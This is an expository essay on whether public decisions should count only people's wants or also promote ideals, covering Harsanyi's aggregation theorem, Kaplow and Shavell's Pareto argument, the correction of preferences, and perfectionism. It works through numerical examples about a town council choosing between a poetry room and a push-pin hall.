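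Counting only what people want may not be neutral. A devout resident who asks for a chapel thinks the town should build it because people owe God worship, not because she wants it. A council that records her request as a preference with a score of 7 avoids ranking poetry above push-pin, but it has already rejected her view of what counts as a reason for public action. And if the aim is only to avoid ranking people's lives, the council could give each resident an equal sum to spend without measuring anyone's satisfaction.

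### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Someone who accepts all three arguments for counting only wants still needs a way to combine wants that conflict. Harsanyi thought a society should add them up. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, his 1955 paper contains three separate arguments for doing so, including the aggregation theorem.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries are consistent in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern required.
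- The ranking made on society's behalf is consistent in the same way.
- If at least one person prefers one option to another and nobody has the opposite preference, that option is socially better. This is a strong form of the Pareto principle.

Harsanyi proved that any such society must rank options as if by a weighted sum of people's utilities, W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, where W is social welfare, each U is one person's utility, and each a is that person's fixed positive weight.

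An example shows why other rules fail. Suppose plan X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, plan Y gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, and plan Z gives them 0.4 each. A society that cares about equality might rank Z above both X and Y. Consistency requires it to rank Z above a coin toss between X and Y, since it prefers Z to either result of the toss. But Ann and Bob would both prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each, so the Pareto principle requires society to prefer it too. The egalitarian ranking therefore breaks one of the assumptions. A weighted sum avoids the conflict. With equal weights, X, Y and the toss all score 1, and Z scores 0.8.

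An egalitarian can reply by rejecting the assumptions. The toss is sure to leave either Ann or Bob with nothing, and Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Some economists also doubt that the consistency conditions apply to a society as they do to a person. If X and Y are equally good, those conditions imply that the toss is no better than giving everything to Ann, yet most people would think the toss fairer.

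The theorem also does not determine the weights. The three assumptions allow Ann a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 100. Harsanyi added a fourth assumption, that society treats everyone symmetrically, to make the weights equal. But equal weights mean little unless Ann's and Bob's utilities are measured in the same units, because rescaling one person's utilities can change which option wins, as it did in the town of five. Greaves, who is otherwise sympathetic to Harsanyi, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

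Comparisons between people therefore have to come from outside the theorem. Harsanyi thought we make them by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and assuming that, once we allow for such differences, people react to things in much the same way. He admitted that no observation could test this assumption, but pointed out that we already rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all. He also thought we can't avoid making such comparisons, since a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most, however badly it judges. The philosopher John Broome argues in Fehige and Wessels's collection that such comparisons can't come from preference orderings alone, even if we include preferences about whose life one would rather lead.

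A different objection, from Sen and the economist John Weymark, is that the lottery numbers may not measure well-being. Ann's score of 0.7 for the film might show only that she dislikes risk. Squaring her numbers gives the three evenings scores of 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps them in the same order, and nothing in the theorem shows that the original numbers are the true measure of how well off she is. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" was probably too vague for there to be a true measure, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise in his own way. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also defend the theorem against Sen, and conclude that it does support a weighted form of the utilitarian sum. Sen had also asked for weights that do not vary with people's preferences, and Mongin (1994) sought to provide them through a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets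 of preferences instead of one.

The theorem has a more basic limit in the dispute between wants and ideals, because its utilities need not represent wants. Greaves reads each person's ordering as a ranking of what is better for that person, and leaves open whether this depends on preference. A perfectionist who thinks that poetry improves Bob's life whatever he wants could build that judgment into Bob's utilities and get a weighted sum of excellence. The theorem supports adding up whatever makes people's lives go well, which is a sum of satisfied wants only if we also accept preference autonomy or something like it.

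### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argued more directly against ideals such as rewarding merit or making the punishment fit the crime. They proved that any method that gives such ideals weight of their own must in some cases rank one state of the world above another that everyone prefers.

Suppose a town of 100 people is choosing between two penal codes, and punishments fit the crimes under only one of them. Every resident has a utility of 50 under either code. The council adds up the utilities and gives the fitting code 20 extra points for justice. Now suppose the other code is slightly cheaper to run, so each resident would get a rebate worth 0.1 units of utility under it.

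| Option | Utility of each resident | Total utility | Points for justice | Council's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting code | 50 | 5,000 | 20 | 5,020 |
| Ill-fitting code | 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ill-fitting code with rebate | 50.1 | 5,010 | 0 | 5,010 |

All 100 residents prefer the ill-fitting code with the rebate, yet the council still ranks it below the fitting code.

The general proof follows the same steps. If a method depends on something besides utilities, it must score two states differently even though everyone has the same utility in both. Otherwise, utilities alone would determine the score. If the lower-scoring state gains a little of some good that everyone wants, everyone will prefer it to the other state. But Kaplow and Shavell assume that the method is continuous, so a small enough gain changes the score only slightly and the state that everyone prefers still scores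 lower. Giving the ideal less weight doesn't remove the conflict. With one point for justice instead of 20, a rebate worth 0.001 to each resident would add only 0.1 to the total, and the council would still choose the fitting code.

However, the less weight the council gives to the ideal, the smaller the loss everyone may have to accept. With 20 points for justice, the council overrides the residents only when the rebate is worth less than 0.2 to each of them. Someone who cares about just punishment might think that loss is reasonable.

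Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, answered earlier versions of the proof by showing that some ideals escape it. The simplest is an ideal that only breaks ties, which keeps the Pareto principle by giving up continuity. Chang also described a bigger role for fairness, in which people are entitled to the fairest arrangement unless they unanimously agree to give it up. Fairness can then still settle matters on which they disagree. Kaplow and Shavell objected that even a tiny saving could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replied that this happens only when everyone prefers the saving.

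A drawback of Chang's scheme is that its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available, because people can bargain only with an entitlement they could claim. This violates the independence condition, and Kaplow and Shavell called the result absurd. But it isn't a contradiction, and Chang's examples show that the word "any" in Kaplow and Shavell's title is too strong without the further conditions.

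Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title, accepted the proof for a single society with one fixed set of preferences. They pointed out that welfarism, as social choice theorists use the term, also requires the rule for turning utilities into a ranking to stay the same for every set of preferences a society might have. Kaplow and Shavell need further assumptions to establish that.

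This leaves room for an ideal. Suppose the town of five gives double weight to anyone who prefers poetry. With the original scores, the push-pin hall gets 24 from the four players and 2 from the poetry lover, for a total of 26, while the poetry room gets 12 and 24, for a total of 36. Every weight is positive, so the council never overrides a unanimous preference. If we swap the names of the buildings, the four residents become the poetry lovers, and their favourite wins by 49 to 36. The rule now ranks the same two lists of scores in the opposite order, so it is ideal-regarding. Harsanyi's theorem also leaves room for an ideal unless the weights have to be equal.

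Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed with the comment but called it irrelevant to their purpose. They are right that the original proof applies to people who believe in just punishment or reward for merit, since those people want society to act on these principles even when everyone is equally well off either way. An ideal that works only through unequal weights is also hard to defend, since it makes some citizens count for less because of their tastes.

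### Doubts about the Pareto principle

Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion applies only to people who accept the Pareto principle. Harsanyi called the principle "a very weak and hardly objectionable moral postulate", and most economists would agree. But someone who believes in just punishment can accept that the proof is valid and reject the principle. If it matters that punishments fit crimes, it presumably matters more than a trivial rebate, and it's not obvious why it should stop mattering when everyone gets the rebate.

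Sen and Williams argue that the principle's importance depends on what one already thinks is valuable. It must be important if utility is the only thing of value, but we may have to set it aside if rights also matter in themselves or affect how much a given preference should count. Sen had already shown that the principle can conflict with even a modest right to run one's own life. The proof is therefore less useful for persuading someone who isn't already close to holding a want-regarding view.

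People can also agree on something because they are mistaken. Suppose two neighbours dispute a strip of land worth 10 to either of them. They could split it and have 5 each, or go to court at a cost of 2 each. If both are 90 percent sure of winning, each expects to gain 7 by suing, so both prefer to sue. They can't both be right, and after paying for the case they will have 6 between them instead of 10. Greaves cites an argument by the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem when everyone accepts the same probabilities, as with a fair coin, but people seldom agree that closely about what a new law will do.

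## Correcting people's wants before counting them

Many people who think only wants matter also think that uncorrected wants are the wrong ones to satisfy. In his 1977 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, which Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences from their "true" ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour, and may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi counted only the true ones. He thought it absurd that we should owe people as much help with their utterly unreasonable wants as with their reasonable ones. His proposal is attractive because it seems to correct people by their own standards.

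### Wants that depend on false beliefs

Suppose a thirsty hiker wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. If he drinks, he gets what he wants and falls ill. The usual correction is to replace his actual preference with his informed preference, which is what he would want if he knew about the pollution.

In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the available facts, a process he named "cognitive psychotherapy". He meant the process to be free of values, so nobody may praise, scold or reward the person during it. In 1986 Peter Railton refined the idea by identifying a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual one to want. For example, a fully informed hiker has no use for a water-testing kit, because he already knows which rivers are safe, but he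 would want his ignorant self to carry one.

Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends counting actual desires instead. He agrees that drinking is bad for the hiker, but he explains this without appealing to what the hiker would want if he were informed. Suppose drinking satisfies a desire of strength 8, and the illness frustrates other desires with a combined strength of 30. The hiker ends up at −22, whereas staying thirsty would have left him at −8. Satisfying the desire is therefore good in itself but bad overall. Heathwood supports the claim that it is good in itself by comparing two stretches of life that both end before the illness begins. The one in which the hiker drinks is plainly better than the one in which his throat stays parched.

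Heathwood treats desires that come from advertising in much the same way. A man who orders a gadget after a late night of television often no longer wants it when it arrives. Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get what they wanted, so this man gains nothing. If he is still delighted with the gadget, he has benefited, however the advertisement influenced him.

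The two approaches usually lead a town council to the same decision. Suppose residents ask for a pump on a polluted river. A council that corrects wants first would refuse because informed residents would not have asked for the pump, while one that counts actual wants would refuse because the pump would frustrate more wants than it satisfied. The second council has the easier job, since predicting that people will fall ill is easier than predicting what they would think if they knew everything. The approaches can lead to different decisions when knowledge would change what someone cares about. Suppose Bob would love opera if he knew it thoroughly, but he never will. A simple informed-preference theory implies that opera tickets are good for him, although he would be bored all evening. Railton's version avoids this because it counts what an informed Bob would want for his actual self, and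 he would be unlikely to want that self to sit through an opera.

Heathwood does not count every urge, though. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) he discusses a case of Parfit's in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and promises you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose and satisfy it at once. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. If every satisfied desire is a benefit, this person has done you a great favour, which is hard to believe. Parfit suggested counting only preferences about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Heathwood counts only desires for things that the person finds truly appealing, which leaves out a bare compulsion. This too is a correction, but it depends on how someone wants a thing, not on what the person knows or what the thing is worth.

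### Agreeing to a duel

False beliefs can also make a whole group agree, as with the neighbours who both expected to win in court. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight at dawn, although either could back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which means death. Each therefore prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If both are 85 percent sure of winning, each expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, so both prefer it. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4.

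The two men agree only because their opposite tastes and contradictory beliefs cancel out. Mongin (2017), in a paper he wrote in 1997, called this "spurious unanimity". Under the ordinary Pareto principle, society should rank the duel above peace because both men do. Gilboa and colleagues would apply the principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They proved that a society meets this restricted condition exactly when its utilities and its probabilities are each a weighted combination of its members'. Earlier economists had shown that the unrestricted principle generally rules this out. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that it must stop the duel.

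Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish tastes from beliefs in the same way as Mongin and d'Aspremont. They would respect a unanimous preference only if everyone could hold it under the same set of beliefs. The duel fails this test because no shared belief gives both men more than a five-in-six chance of winning.

People may also agree on the probabilities for bad reasons. Suppose a gas pipe runs under one of four plots, A, B, C or D, and digging is safe only if the pipe is under B or C. Ann's records rule out C and D, and Bob's rule out B and D. Each therefore thinks there is a 50 percent chance that digging is safe, and both will want to dig if the gain is large enough. But their records together show that the pipe is under A. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes this problem, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato named "complementary ignorance",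 and points out that even the restricted Pareto condition would require society to follow the mistaken unanimous preference.

More trouble arises when people can't settle on exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that one version of the Pareto principle can then conflict with respecting everyone's tastes, even if they all consider the same range of probabilities. None of these repairs involves a view about duelling itself, so a council could adopt them all and still give full weight to a gentleman's love of honour.

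### Strangers and enemies

Giving people better information doesn't solve the problem of Parfit's stranger, whose recovery you want but never hear about, because your want doesn't rest on a mistake. One common correction is to count only the wants people have about their own lives. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. If a fan's greatest wish is for his team to win, a victory is surely good for him, even though the wish is about the team.

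Heathwood still takes the case of the stranger seriously, and thinks that such cases probably refute the simple theory of actual desires. His own theory counts a desire as satisfied when the person believes that it is. This deals with the stranger, but it has a serious drawback, because a man who wrongly believes that his wife is faithful is then as well off as a man who is right. Heathwood concludes that the best desire theory and the best hedonism are the same theory, so his correction undoes much of the move from pleasure to preference. A council might avoid the problem by dropping the claim that satisfied wants always benefit people. It could then count your wish for the stranger simply because you have it.

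Hostile wants are a more serious problem for a council. Suppose that four of the town's five residents want to see the fifth pelted in the stocks. Each of the four would gain 3 and he would lose 10, so their total gain would exceed his loss by 2. Better information may not change what the four want, because they already know how much it would hurt him and want it for that reason.

Harsanyi excluded preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even those a fully informed person would still have. He argued that our moral duties to others come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. On this view, the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences should not count. If we exclude the four residents' malice, only the victim's loss of 10 remains.

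Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, defends correcting preferences in this way against critics who would abandon utility. They point out that a starving person's meal and a sadist's treat may have the same utility, and conclude that we need rights to protect the sadist's victims. Goodin thinks this conclusion is premature, because a preference is more than a number or a place in a ranking. He would examine what lies behind a preference before discarding it.

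It is hard to say where laundering preferences should stop. A man may want a house on a certain street only because no one of another race lives there, and his bid looks like any other buyer's. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats personal preferences that arise from preferences about other people as a separate problem from open malice. Ronald Dworkin objected more broadly to counting preferences about what others should have. Harsanyi admitted that he had no full theory of which interests are legitimate, and said that a satisfactory one would be a major step forward for utilitarians.

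Heathwood would count the satisfaction of hostile desires toward a person's welfare. He considers a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and who succeeds. He thinks the terrorist is doing well, and that we are outraged partly because such a terrible person is doing well. This seems right about the terrorist's welfare, but it means that the reason to stop him has to come from something else. A council that adds up satisfied wants could find that reason only in the children's suffering, and with enough terrorists, their satisfied wants might outweigh it.

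### The man who counts blades of grass

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls described a man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. His wants need neither information nor laundering, since he has no false beliefs about grass and wishes nobody harm. Even if Brandt showed him every fact there is, he would still want to count grass.

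Rawls concluded that counting grass is good for this man, because he defined a person's good by the plan of life that is rational for that person. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as an early aversion to company that makes the man count grass to avoid people. But if the man by nature enjoys nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, a rational plan for him centres on counting. Rawls thought such a man would be very surprising, because people generally prefer activities that draw on more of their abilities. But he said that his definition of a person's good would hold even if that generalisation proved false.

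On the opposite view, the man would be better off if he wanted something more worthwhile and got it. Heathwood, who sides with Rawls, considers what critics could mean by calling the activity pointless and concludes that it lacks excellence. It isn't joyless, and it doesn't fail as a means to something else, since the man counts for counting's sake. It is morally neutral, but so are stamp collecting and playing the piano, which few people would call pointless. Heathwood treats excellence and welfare as separate scales for ranking a life. The grass-counter's life ranks low for excellence, but we would probably harm him if we stopped him counting.

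That last point is weaker than it looks. A perfectionist can agree that stopping him would be cruel and still think that he has missed most of what makes a life good. The argument also depends heavily on Rawls's stipulation that nothing can change the man. It therefore has little bearing on a child who could still become either a counter or a pianist, and councils that pay for schools are mostly dealing with children.

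Heathwood insists that a theory of welfare does not by itself settle which lives we ought to promote. The council could agree with him that counting grass is good for the man and still fund piano lessons, because it cares about excellence as well as welfare. To remain want-regarding, it would also have to hold that excellence should not influence what it funds, and the case of the grass-counter does not establish that.

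### Wants that change with the display

The corrections so far assume that people have settled wants underneath their mistakes. Behavioural economists have given reasons to doubt this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then named a price for selling it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference seems irrational, but nothing in the experiment shows which figure is the mistake.

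The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein discuss a similar problem in a cafeteria, where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director can't just give people what they want, because what they want depends on how she arranges the counter. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say she should arrange it to make customers "better off, as judged by themselves". They explain this in terms of the decisions people would make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this way of reconstructing people's preferences "preference purification".

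Some economists have turned purification into a statistical procedure. Infante and colleagues cite a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient had earlier answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers contradict each other. The analyst uses them to estimate how much the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities, removes both effects, and recommends the treatment that best satisfies the corrected preferences.

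Infante and colleagues object that purifiers picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They give Joe the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, and ask whether this "SuperReasoner" would still be swayed by the display. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. But these facts don't determine how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth, and Joe's own values may not settle it either. If they don't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but he would be inventing it, so nobody could claim that Joe had it all along.

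This is a strong objection to the cafeteria proposal, though it doesn't rule out every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than it needs to for the same electricity has probably made a mistake. Purification works there because almost everyone wants to pay less. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. That avoids the doubtful psychology, but attitudes can often be made to fit in more than one way. A student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12, at $7.12 or at any price in between.

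Thoma (2020) points out that orthodox welfare economists hoped to avoid paternalism by relying on people's own preferences, but that inconsistent choices make it unclear how they still can. Sugden's answer is to stop looking for true preferences and put opportunity before welfare, a position he defends in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. On his view, more opportunity is in each person's interest, even if their choices are inconsistent. A cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit serves Joe well without anyone having to find out which he really prefers.

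*Taking psychology seriously* calls this a step in the right direction but argues that Sugden draws too little on what psychologists know about agency. Sugden's principle also runs into difficulty in the town that can afford only one building. The push-pin hall gives some residents opportunities that the poetry room would give to others, so neither choice gives everyone more opportunity. The principle is also not strictly want-regarding, because it values opportunity itself and not just the satisfaction people get from using it.

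### Preferences as evidence

Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that even informed, rational and "spruced up" preferences do not constitute well-being. He defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant, which may include duty or other people's good. In Heathwood's example, you and a friend both long for the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full so that your friend will eat it. You crave the slice all evening but never regret your choice. Your preference was satisfied, even though the benefit went to your friend.

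Hausman instead treats preferences as evidence of welfare. People usually know something about what is good for them, so when they are well informed, thinking clearly and choosing for their own benefit, their preferences are a fair guide to their welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, apply this to cost–benefit analysis, in which economists measure benefits by what people are willing to pay. Economists can keep doing this where preferences are good evidence of welfare, without claiming that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences.

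This means purification needs no theory of an inner agent. An analyst who sets aside a choice someone made in a panic is discarding a bad reading, like one from a thermometer left in the sun. Hausman also has doubts about nudging, because he thinks it can reduce people's control over their own choices. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to him, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse behavioural welfare economics.

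Hausman thinks preferences can serve as evidence of well-being whichever theory of well-being is correct. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this does not yet fully solve the economists' problem, because they still need grounds for believing that the evidence is reliable. It is hard to see how they could find such grounds while staying neutral about well-being. In one field experiment, office workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were hungrier. Someone who thinks well-being is enjoyment might trust the afternoon choice of a chocolate bar, while someone who thinks health is good in itself would trust the earlier choice of an apple.

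### Whether correction brings in an ideal

The invariance test holds people's scores fixed, so it can miss an ideal that has already shaped them. For example, a council could "correct" every taste for push-pin into a taste for poetry and then add up the results neutrally. We therefore have to test the correction as well. We can do this by comparing two people who want different things but know the same facts, reason equally well and want things equally strongly. If the council changes only one person's wants, it is relying on something besides their wants.

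Correcting factual errors passes this test, because the poet, the push-pin player and the grass-counter all keep their wants unless those wants depend on a mistake. A correction would fail if the council treated the man's love of grass-counting as proof that he was confused. Mill's test had the same weakness, since he could disqualify anyone who settled on the lower pleasures.

On the strict definition, Harsanyi's exclusion of malice makes his principle ideal-regarding. Suppose the four residents would each gain 3 from a noisy bandstand, and the fifth would lose 10 through lack of sleep. The numbers are the same as for the stocks, but Harsanyi would allow the bandstand and forbid the stocks. His ideal is goodwill between citizens rather than poetry or high culture, and most people would think the principle better for including it. But he then can't object to other ideals merely because they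 depend on more than the amount and distribution of satisfaction. A principle that counts only people's wants about their own lives also depends on what they want, though it doesn't favour any particular way of living.

Self-control is harder to classify. It is the office worker's own standard if it means acting on what she judges best, but someone else's if it means choosing the apple, since she may have thought it over and decided that a chocolate bar is worth the calories. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about a two-year-old who wants more chocolate than is good for him. His parent may be right to refuse, but the child has made no mistake, because he wants a real pleasure for the only reasons he can understand.

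Even correcting people's preferences for consistency can impose a standard they don't hold. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. These choices violated the axioms of his own theory of rational decision. He decided that the axioms were right and changed his mind, although he still felt drawn to his first answers. Savage corrected himself by a standard he had accepted, but the unconscious patient may never have heard of these axioms and might have rejected them. A doctor who uses them to correct the patient's answers is therefore relying on an ideal of rational choice that the patient may not share.

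## The case for excellence as a public aim

Anyone who corrects people's wants before counting them risks relying on a standard that those people don't share. Perfectionists, who want governments to promote excellence for its own sake, defend such standards openly. Steven Wall, who defends one version of this view, surveys the others in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). Some perfectionists think a great symphony has value beyond what it does for human lives, while others care about symphonies because writing or understanding one is part of an excellent human life.

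### The reasons behind people's wants

The best argument for perfectionism starts from the observation that people usually want things because they think those things are worth having. A woman who asks the town for a poetry room wants it because she finds poems beautiful or thinks they teach her something. She doesn't believe that her wanting poetry makes it good. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz built a theory of practical reason on this observation. According to Floyd, in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, Raz held that a desire should, and normally does, disappear once a person stops believing that its object is worthwhile. His example of an unintelligible want is wishing to paint potatoes green for no further reason.

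A want-regarding council that gives 12 points to the woman's wish for poetry would give 12 points to an equally strong wish to paint potatoes. It records how much she wants the room but not why. If she came to think that poetry was empty posturing, she would stop wanting the room, and she wouldn't think the town had done her much good by building it. In this sense, a council that serves people's wants but ignores worth is ignoring their reasons for having those wants.

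The council can fairly reply that, when she changes her mind, it can lower her score without judging poetry itself. It can build the room because she matters, even though she wants it because she thinks poetry is good. People often treat their friends this way, for example by buying a friend a record they find dull because they know she will love it. And some wants, like thirst, hardly depend on a judgment of worth.

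Raz's theory also limits what the argument can prove. He thought that many good things are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Floyd gives medicine and law as examples among careers, and chess and fox-hunting among pastimes. Reason rules out some options, and people then choose among the rest according to their tastes and the goals they already have. If poetry and push-pin are both worthwhile and neither is better, the town has to go back to asking its residents what they want. The argument from people's reasons therefore gives a council better grounds for refusing to buy green paint for potatoes than for preferring poetry to push-pin.

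### How much excellence should count

Perfectionists disagree about whether excellence is the only public aim or one of several. *A Theory of Justice* describes the single-aim view as directing a society to maximise human achievement in art, science and culture. Scanlon, in *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, points out that such a theory would protect people's freedom to pursue their own interests only if that freedom were the most effective way to produce excellence. In the version Rawls found in Nietzsche, the lives of great men such as Socrates and Goethe have absolute weight, and other people matter only for what they contribute to such lives.

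On the milder view, excellence is one aim to weigh against others such as liberty and equality. *The Perfectionisms of John Rawls* (1998) calls the two views strict and weak perfectionism, and notes that Rawls associated the weak one with Aristotle. In 1907 the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall argued for giving more resources to people who are "more capable of good". He also considered who would benefit, and thought that the rest of their own generation would gain indirectly and that later generations would all gain directly. His reasoning recalls the claim that modern Europe owes much to ancient Athens, which relied on slaves. Even a council that weighs excellence against other aims can therefore do terrible things if it gives them too little weight.

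Wall describes a position in between, on which everyone's excellence counts but greater achievements count for more. Suppose a town can pay either for a master class that raises one pianist from 99 to 100 on some scale of musical excellence, or for lessons that raise ten beginners from 9 to 10. If every point has the same value, the lessons are ten times as good. If the value of a person's playing is the square of the score, the master class is better, because it adds 199 and the lessons add 190. With an eleventh beginner, the lessons would add 209, and the town should choose them.

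The American philosopher Thomas Nagel leaned towards giving the highest achievements this kind of extra weight. He thought producing the best things was as important as spreading things that are good enough, and that equality could not justify letting exquisite houses disappear because not everyone can have one. But perfectionism doesn't have to favour the gifted. Spinoza thought a person can gain the most important goods, such as understanding, without leaving less for anyone else. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka pointed out that a perfectionist may also think it unfair to sacrifice one person's pursuit of excellence to increase the total.

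The weighing view is much easier to defend than the strict one, and most arts policies need it. The council that gave the poetry room five extra points held such a view, since it would still have built the push-pin hall if residents had wanted it enough.

### Human nature and valuable options

Any council that gives excellence some weight needs to know what excellence is. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka worked out one answer in 1993, that an excellent life develops the capacities central to human nature, such as rationality. This gives a reason for valuing mathematics that doesn't depend on a critic's taste. It also allows for many kinds of good life, because one person may develop best through art and another through athletics. But it is hard to say which capacities are central. People are also good at deceiving each other, for example, and few people would want a public programme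 to develop that capacity. A successful theory would have to give a reason for excluding such capacities, and Wall reports doubts that any account of human nature can both give plausible results and explain them.

Other perfectionists list the goods directly, without deriving them from human nature. Typical entries are friendship, knowledge and the experience of beauty. This avoids Hurka's problem, but they still have to explain why those things are on the list and grass-counting is not. If their only answer is that thoughtful people who know both prefer friendship, their argument is the same as Mill's appeal to competent judges.

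Raz started from autonomy, a person's ability to shape his or her own life. He argued that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, so having a hundred worthless options makes nobody better off. Floyd lists three duties that follow from this. We must tolerate other people's ways of life, help everyone develop the inner capacities that autonomy requires, and provide everyone with an adequate range of valuable options. The third duty could require a state to pay for a minority's religious building, schools or art form, as long as somebody would benefit. Raz accepted that small groups might need disproportionate support. His view is very different from Nietzsche's, and it could favour the push-pin hall if push-pin were a worthwhile game with only a few players left.

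Floyd objects that this duty conflicts with Raz's own account of how reasonable people choose. An opera lover who has no interest in folk dancing is not making a mistake, because neither art is better than the other. She has good reason to pursue the goals she already has, so she may vote against paying for the dancers. Most people, by definition, don't follow a minority art, so most voters are in her position, and public support will fall short of what Raz thought people owe each other. This is a serious political problem for Raz, but it doesn't show that the duty is mistaken, because the opera lover may still owe the dancers something as a taxpayer even though it is reasonable for her to spend her evenings at the opera.

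Wall accepts a limited form of neutrality. If two ideals both have followers in a society and reason can't rank one above the other, a state that promotes the good should not favour one over the other. Under this principle, the council should not give poetry a bonus over push-pin if reason can't rank the two, but it could still favour both over something worthless.

Whether perfectionism threatens freedom depends on what it counts as good. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, acknowledges that some versions have been hostile to liberty or equality, but notes that one that values self-direction favours liberty. Such a version can still allow some coercion. Wall gives the example of a ban on dangerous drugs that prevents many people from ruining their lives and limits the individuality of only a few. Someone who values autonomy only as one part of a good life may have to support the ban.

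### Barry's doubt about counting only wants

In *Political Argument*, Barry doubted that many people are consistently want-regarding. He thought many might accept the position, which he called the "liberal" view, in the abstract, but that far fewer would accept its implications in every case. This was his judgment rather than a survey finding. People had asked him whether want-regarding principles were worth analysing in detail if ideals could always modify the conclusions. The analysis is probably worthwhile, because a council with ideals still needs to know how much of what people want it is giving up for those ideals.

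Barry's observation weakens the claim that counting only wants is the ordinary view and that ideals need special justification. It doesn't show that ideals are correct, because people who abandon a principle when they dislike its results may be giving in to prejudice, and the principle may be right.

A dispute about social media shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone is relying on an ideal. The columnist Ezra Klein has called for regulating social media and AI companies with human flourishing in mind, because he thinks we can't otherwise judge whether a digital life is helping or harming someone. Liberal Currents' *Ezra Klein, Self-Harm, and Liberal Perfectionism* replies that governments already require seat belts without deciding what a flourishing life is. The essay rejects strict state neutrality, but argues that evidence of harm and social cost would justify regulation, and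 warns that Klein's proposals would mean near-constant monitoring of children. This is a good reply if the concern is injury or misery, but it doesn't help a parent who thinks a childhood of scrolling is a waste even if the child is content and grows into a contented adult. That parent is relying on an ideal, and is the kind of person Barry had in mind.

### Paying for art

Arts funding is a common test case for perfectionism because few people would defend it as a way to prevent harm. ArtsJournal's *Book diary April 27* (2022) explains that economists normally judge grants to artists, or free "culture passes" for young people, only by their effect on well-being. That framework has no place for the idea that a society must pursue the highest achievements in music whether or not anyone notices. Bentham went further and left the arts of amusement to private buyers.

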